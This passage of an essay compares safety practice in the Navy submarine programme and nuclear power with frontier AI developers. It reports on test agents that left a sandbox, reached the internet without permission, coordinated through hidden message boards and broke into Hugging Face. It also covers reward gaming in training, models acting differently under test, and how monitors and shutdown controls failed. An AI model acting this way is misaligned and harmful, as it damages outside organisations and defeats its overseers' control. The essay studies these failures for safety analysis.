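People who run a successful safety programme can also grow careless, and the Navy uses past accidents to prevent this. Staff study the loss of Thresher in their training. The Navy's separate nuclear-propulsion programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people since 1996, while NASA itself made little use of its accidents in training new engineers. Leaders of the nuclear-propulsion programme also insist on hearing minority opinions about a proposal, and if nobody offers one, they must examine the proposal critically themselves.

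NASA knew about SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) records that NASA set up a joint team with the Navy in August 2002. NASA's members spent the rest of the year studying SUBSAFE and finished an interim report on 20 December, four weeks before Columbia took off on its final flight.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

Nuclear power companies couldn't copy the Navy's chain of command, because dozens of separate firms owned the plants. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A misleading light indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

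The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency water at first, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened.

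In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), shortly after a presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Its first head, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. INPO collects fault reports from every American nuclear plant, works out which faults matter to other plants, and sends out warnings. With such a system, the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

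INPO also inspects each plant roughly every two years, sending a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other plants. The team stays about two weeks and watches people work. Its members can often tell when control room staff are behaving differently for visitors, because they run control rooms too. The borrowed staff take home the good practices they see. INPO then grades the inspected plant and tells the owner's chief executive the grade. The industry's chief executives also hear how the plants compare at a private annual meeting, where the owner of a badly run plant has to face other executives whose businesses it endangers.

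INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on the power of others, some of which comes from insurance. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners help to pay for a large accident at any one plant. He also reports that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is openly contemptuous of the government regulator and probably overstates the act's importance. In 1979 an owner's share was at most 5 million dollars per reactor for each accident, which was little compared with the cost of a closed plant. Congress raised the limit to 63 million dollars in 1988.

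Owners had more reason to fear the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the NRC tightened its own inspections and safety rules while the industry was reforming itself. If a second accident had turned the public against nuclear power, even careful owners might have lost their plants.

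The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests how the two kinds of pressure work together. INPO criticised the plant privately for years, but the plant's managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO's persuasion worked because the NRC's power backed it.

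American nuclear plants improved a great deal. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. Reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at around 90% from the early 2000s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC's new rules took effect over the same years and the better operators bought many plants from the worse ones. The gain in output shows that safety and profit can rise together over twenty years, though reform usually reduces output at first.

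Peer inspection can also miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. The NRC had wanted the lid inspected by the end of 2001 but let the owner keep the plant running for six more weeks. Staff had seen deposits from the leak for years and come to regard them as a cleaning problem.

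### Counting what organisations learn from failure

These cases suggest that organisations learn mostly from disasters. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tested this on rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They modelled the chance that a launch would fail using the number of earlier successes and failures at the same organisation, giving less weight to older launches.

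Organisations that had failed more often were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from earlier successes. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At a constant rate of loss, those shares would fall to 56% and less than 1% after five years. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai illustrates the difference by noting that NASA barely followed up the foam damage to the shuttle Atlantis, while the loss of Columbia led to 29 recommended changes.

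The statistical evidence is less secure than the example. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed that a common method in this research, which they identify in Madsen and Desai's study among others, can produce evidence of learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. The standard analysis still indicated that past failures made new ones less likely.

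The trouble arises because the failures divide the data into runs of successes that each end in a failure. Within each run, failure therefore appears to become more likely as successes accumulate. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the analysis offsets this false trend by attributing a drop in risk to each past failure. A second problem makes such results look more certain than they are. In the random data, about half the tests were statistically significant, when only 5% should have been.

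Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launch data, and they accept that extra controls can weaken the effect. But they applied a better method to liver transplants, looking only at the next few operations after each outcome, and found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. The difference between 89% and 34% should therefore not be taken at face value, though rocket builders may still learn something from failed launches.

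Even when organisations learn real lessons about safety, those lessons may not last. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) uses the history of NASA to develop a theory that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. In this theory, a serious error shifts attention towards safety and away from efficiency or innovation. As the memory of the error fades, attention returns to the other goals, which creates the conditions for the next error.

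They tested the theory on 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of them had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. These companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. Their extra caution declined over time. Polidoro said that no company in the data managed to concentrate on safety and other goals at once.

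But patents and trials are indirect measures of attention. A company that has lost an important drug has less money to invent new ones, and the regulator may demand more trials whether or not the company's priorities have changed. A fall in testing could also mean the company has solved the problem. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that companies forgot.

If attention fades, safer organisations find it harder to maintain. Suppose the extra attention that follows an accident halves every four years. An organisation that has an accident every four years always keeps at least half of that extra attention. After 17 years, the interval between NASA's two accidents, only about 5% is left.

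### Why some reforms lasted

SUBSAFE and INPO carry out scheduled inspections that look for missing records or careless habits, so managers hear about safety problems even in years when nothing has gone wrong. This makes feedback on safety closer to the regular feedback that sales figures provide.

NASA also had regular reviews, a safety office and an anonymous reporting system, but it handled reviewers' objections differently. Under SUBSAFE, an uncertified submarine stays in shallow water, and the manager who wants it at sea can't overrule the decision. A bad INPO report reaches a chief executive who knows that insurers and the NRC are watching. At NASA, objections went to the managers responsible for the schedule, who also funded the objector's department.

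Three organisations are too few to establish this as a rule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board chose the Navy's programmes for comparison because of their good records, and did not look for organisations that had independent inspectors and still failed. Submarines and reactors also change slowly. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after Three Mile Island, so inspectors could spend decades learning the same few designs. TerraPower, which is developing a different type of reactor, is the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Its plant will test INPO inspectors' knowledge more than the familiar designs do.

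In each case, people had a usable warning well before the accident but changed their practice only afterwards:

| Hazard | Earlier warning | Accident | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine pipe joints | Poor test results before Thresher's last voyage | April 1963 | Depth limits at once, certification rules in December 1963 |
| Reactor valve | Same fault at Davis-Besse, September 1977 | March 1979 | INPO founded in December 1979 |
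| Shuttle O-rings | Erosion in November 1981 | January 1986 | Redesigned joint flew in September 1988 |
| Shuttle foam | Loss of foam from the same part of the tank, June 1983 | February 2003 | Redesigned tank flew in July 2005 |

The adaptation lag was nearly seven years for the O-rings and 22 years for the foam. A table of accidents leaves out the warnings that worked, such as the faulty wiring that led NASA to ground its shuttles.

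The Navy, the nuclear power industry and NASA could also recover from their accidents. The Navy could keep its other submarines in shallow water while it investigated. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about a billion dollars, but the other plants kept running. NASA had three shuttles left after Challenger and grounded them for 32 months. People who want AI developers to copy nuclear power or aviation are recommending methods that those industries developed largely after accidents they could recover from.

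An organisation that could not recover from an accident would have to learn from near misses instead. Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations did this poorly. In the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, nobody was hurt and the cause was known, but one engineer's memo was not enough to get a warning to the other plants within 18 months.

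## What AI developers have changed in their safety practice since 2023

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, began writing safety rules before they had a serious accident. They publish many of these rules in safety frameworks, policies that set the safeguards a model requires according to what it can do. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it can reliably stop the model from doing so.

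Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. That autumn the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold were missing. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to work on catastrophic risks. On 18 December it adopted its first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which limited the deployment or further development of a model according to its level of risk. Google followed with a framework in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists among those elements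 a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduces the levels of dangerous capability to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

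OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The company listed AI acting alone over long periods and AI undermining safeguards as subjects for further research. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger.

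### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause development when version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published roadmaps of safety goals and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

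Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. The argument depends on rivals not slowing down as well, which nobody had tested.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new condition looks hard to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company with rivals that close will seldom have a significant lead, so stronger competition weakens the promise.

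### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, using software tools and working through many steps without a person directing each one. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

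Most of what outsiders know about the preceding weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In early May, some agents in training received tasks that required files from the internet, which they were not allowed to use. They began leaving notes for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access.

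Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI then disallowed the access, but OpenAI's own phrase, "instances of disallowed internet access", could simply describe access that the rules already forbade. Either way, the agents continued to get online. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its safety practices fitted new legal requirements. The framework may well have been written without knowledge of what the other team had just seen.

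On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents were using the service so heavily that it went down. Staff investigated on 5 July and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it and did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had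 set up a new message board.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

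Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked it whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own research network, and by 20 July they had found evidence that matched Hugging Face's findings. They stopped the test, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The company reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

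The breach began 46 days after 26 May and 14 days after the alert in June. The delay left a weakness open, and OpenAI says it had also trained the research model while agents had the message board and internet access. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one of the training runs behind the model, they did so more and more often. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had mainly used it on employees' coding agents rather than on research.

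The test gave agents a reason to look for other routes. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and ExploitGym's creators have said that some may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

When they made the decision of 27 June, staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing and thought the test could continue. Hindsight may make that decision look worse than it was, since the same staff may have dealt with many similar alerts that came to nothing, though they had not dismissed this one as a false alarm. OpenAI accepts in its report that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

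Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the missed warnings in May and June. The main evidence for those warnings is OpenAI's own account. It seems credible, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, but it may leave out others.

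### What OpenAI announced in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives rewards for successful attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

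OpenAI was responding both to the accidental Hugging Face breach and to its conclusion on 7 August that Astra, its next major model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated classifiers monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The on-call staff on 27 June knew their alert was genuine, so this rule would have required them to stop the test if the alert had counted as that serious.

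OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also said that the stricter security had delayed its research and that a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to secure systems. These figures and descriptions are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the company did more than write a new document, because it was giving up computing power and time.

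Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

The future of the team behind that framework was in dispute that week. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the breach, and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters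 if a danger doesn't fit clearly within one person's area.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release.

### The September incident and the second pause

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents. It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process might have helped in the summer, when one group of employees knew about the message board and another did not.

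Four days later, a model in training got onto the internet again, despite the new restrictions. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. By comparison, OpenAI had taken a week after the Hugging Face breach ended to discover that its own agents were responsible.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, the State of California alleges that nothing stopped the training run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim, but it is compatible with OpenAI's, which concerns how fast the company noticed the problem rather than how fast it acted. If both are accurate, the reviewer had the alert after 18 minutes and should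 have paused the run by about minute 48, unless the alert was clearly a false alarm. That would mean the new monitoring worked but the new rule for staff did not.

OpenAI has also tested the monitoring on recordings of the July incident. In the test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the September incident provides better evidence because nobody had studied it beforehand, whereas OpenAI had studied the July incident closely before running the test.

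After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later account. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI may have been responding to both.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up or at least delayed a product, which is a bigger sacrifice than promising to be careful. It is unclear from the report whether the model would have passed the tests OpenAI used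 a year earlier.

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured document that argues in detail, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unforeseen behaviour, and said it was still working on a framework for them.

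### OpenAI's account of its new requirements

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company applies during research, when its own employees use a model, and after release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. It also says it is introducing safety cases and asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, although this slows releases.

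OpenAI's new Control Room system can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the systems that run its models, so research projects don't each need their own way of shutting down. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

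The automatic stop is probably more important than the faster switch. If California's account of September is right, nearly all of the two hours passed before anyone decided to stop the run, so a faster switch could have shortened only the time after that decision. An automatic stop doesn't require anyone to decide, though it would interrupt some harmless work. It is still useful only if the monitoring detects what has happened.

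Isolation is also harder to maintain once employees start using a model. They may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, because it would be of little use otherwise. IT之家 reports that at this stage OpenAI relies more on real-time monitoring, system-level protections and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend.

All of this information about OpenAI's practice comes from OpenAI itself. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four outside organisations were about to begin assessing parts of that practice, but they had not yet confirmed that the safeguards worked as described.

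California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a reason for caution about what the company chooses to publish. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators that there were more than 80. On those figures, the public knew about no more than a third of them. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

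OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, but on 30 November it proposed rules for the whole industry, which РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* summarises. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they could monitor their systems well enough. Shared thresholds would also protect a cautious company from losing business to a careless one. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of accepting such a loss.

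### Anthropic's incidents and its delayed training run

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Either Anthropic's staff noticed the first case when it happened and the company took about three months to tell the public, or its monitoring missed the break-in for some or all of that time.

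In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. By its own account, it was not responding to an accident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees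 from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic was voluntarily delaying a model while insisting that its rivals were close behind. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a race. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of the lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Its existing business continued, with two new models released on 9 November and a share listing ten days later. The post offers one piece of evidence in Anthropic's favour. The prospectus the company filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and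 a false statement there would carry legal risk. The post therefore accepts that Anthropic did move something, but doubts that the dates mean much.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Since the same research can make a model both safer and more capable, the effect of the waiting period depends largely on how Anthropic classifies each project.

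### Meta and Google

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its testing had led to the hacking of real systems (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta announced the delay after the event and did not say what it had fixed, so it is difficult to tell whether this was a change in safety practice or an ordinary late product.

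Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Developers also restrict early access when they are short of computing power or want to find faults before a wider launch, so the restriction is weak evidence that Google has changed its safety practice.

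## Whether the same mechanisms operate at AI developers

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier model launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He agreed with other departing employees that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, but he wanted people to look beyond particular rules and new laws to the companies' culture, People Matters reports. If he is right, rewriting the safety framework may help OpenAI as little as a new organisation chart helped the gauge company.

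### Trial and error as a shared belief

Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. The method also depends on the company being able to improve its safeguards after a failure, and he cites a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

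Suppose a developer has one failure a year, and the harm from a failure doubles each year as its models become more capable. If the developer can recover from a failure up to ten times as harmful as the first, it will survive four failures and be ruined by the fifth, which is 16 times as harmful. If it failed only in years one, three and five, it would still be ruined in year five, and would have had only two earlier failures to learn from instead of four.

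The case for iterative deployment is that four survivable failures are worth having if those lessons help the company prevent a fifth. A company that didn't release its models might make its first mistake with a much more capable one. The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. One reason for doubt is Robinson's warning, reported in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, that a model may recognise a safety test and behave well in it, then act differently in real use.

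OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. After the Hugging Face breach, it improved its monitoring, which detected the September incident within minutes. But *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Robinson also cites a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, which is consistent with California's allegation that nothing automatically halted the September training run. Robinson's claim that failures are growing is harder to check. More capable models can plausibly do more damage, but the September incident seems to have done less than the July breach.

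An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did both that autumn, and it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, before the model could harm any customer. However, a company can hold back a model only for a danger it has noticed and taken seriously. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the July breach, and staff had looked at its test two weeks earlier and let it continue. Because the model had not been deployed, the breach was not strictly a failure of iterative deployment, and Robinson's broader complaint about optimism fits it better. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach starts from a belief that it can solve problems as they arise.

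Such a belief could become an unspoken assumption in the way Schein describes. OpenAI grew by releasing products early and correcting them later, so each success seemed to confirm the method. The gauge company, which believed a product was finished when it shipped, would have benefited from some of this habit. But a culture that suits a firm's market can be badly suited to its hazards, and the same habit is dangerous when the unfinished product can break into another company's computers.

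Unlike the gauge company's quality board, OpenAI's staff argue about their method in public. OpenAI is also young. Robinson counted himself among its longest-serving employees after three and a half years, so few people there can have absorbed its habits over a whole career. But a fast-growing company can spread a belief quickly through hiring. Nobody seems to have surveyed the staff of AI developers as Chatman and colleagues surveyed technology firms, so the evidence for a dominant culture at OpenAI is mostly testimony. Robinson was well placed to observe the culture, but he had also decided to leave.

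### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

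On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their claim that communications about the dismissals were making former colleagues "afraid to speak". They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by their account, staff had previously been able to raise concerns and disagree openly.

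Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

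OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company also spoke of a "significant breach of trust". In a staff memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not given details of the dismissals. Its silence doesn't mean it lacked a good reason, since employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private.

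Many of OpenAI's own employees may not know which rule the three broke either. Suppose an engineer there suspects that a monitoring system has a blind spot and wants to ask METR about it. If she knew the rule, she could follow it and make the call. Without knowing, she may decide to wait, even if the company would have been glad to hear from her. This is why the letter also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the three, Mowshowitz argues that expressions of support won't be enough, because OpenAI would have made them whatever it believed. He wants the company to give something up to show its staff that criticism is safe.

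Fear led Nokia's managers to soften bad news, but no comparable evidence has emerged about OpenAI before the breach. In June, the on-call staff worked out what the agents were doing, but the leaders who needed to know did not hear of it. That failure is closer to the case of the gauge company's saleswoman, whose report had no box for what she had seen. While still employed at OpenAI, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. At least part of OpenAI therefore seems to have had a norm of open argument like Intel's before October. The easiest way to judge whether that norm has survived would be to compare internal reports written before and after the dismissals.

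Departures could weaken dissent even if nobody is afraid. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left the company within a few months in 2024, two of them reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. In March's simulation people leave at random, which preserves some variety of opinion. Suppose instead that a company has 1,000 employees, including 100 critics of its approach, and that 30% of the critics and 10% of the others leave each year. If one in ten of their replacements is a critic, the number of critics gradually drops from 100 to about 36, even though the company still recruits as many kinds of people as before. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether anything like this has happened there.

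### Money and habits

Projects at disk-drive makers lost money and staff when no important customer wanted the result, and work to prevent an accident that hasn't happened has no customer either. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned the following year and complained that it had been "struggling for compute" while safety took second place to products. If he was right, OpenAI committed resources to the team and then let product work take them, as the gauge company did when it borrowed its sensor engineers for a refinery.

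More recent decisions count against this. OpenAI now accepts a 20% increase in the computing power that its monitored models need, and Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment. But OpenAI's new figure is not comparable with its earlier 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had. If monitored models used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the increase would amount to 2% of the total. An outsider would need to know how each company divides its computing power and staff each year to say whether safety work is gaining on product work.

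Both companies also have more to lose from delay than they did in 2023. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against developing models that would win customers, while each prepared to go public.

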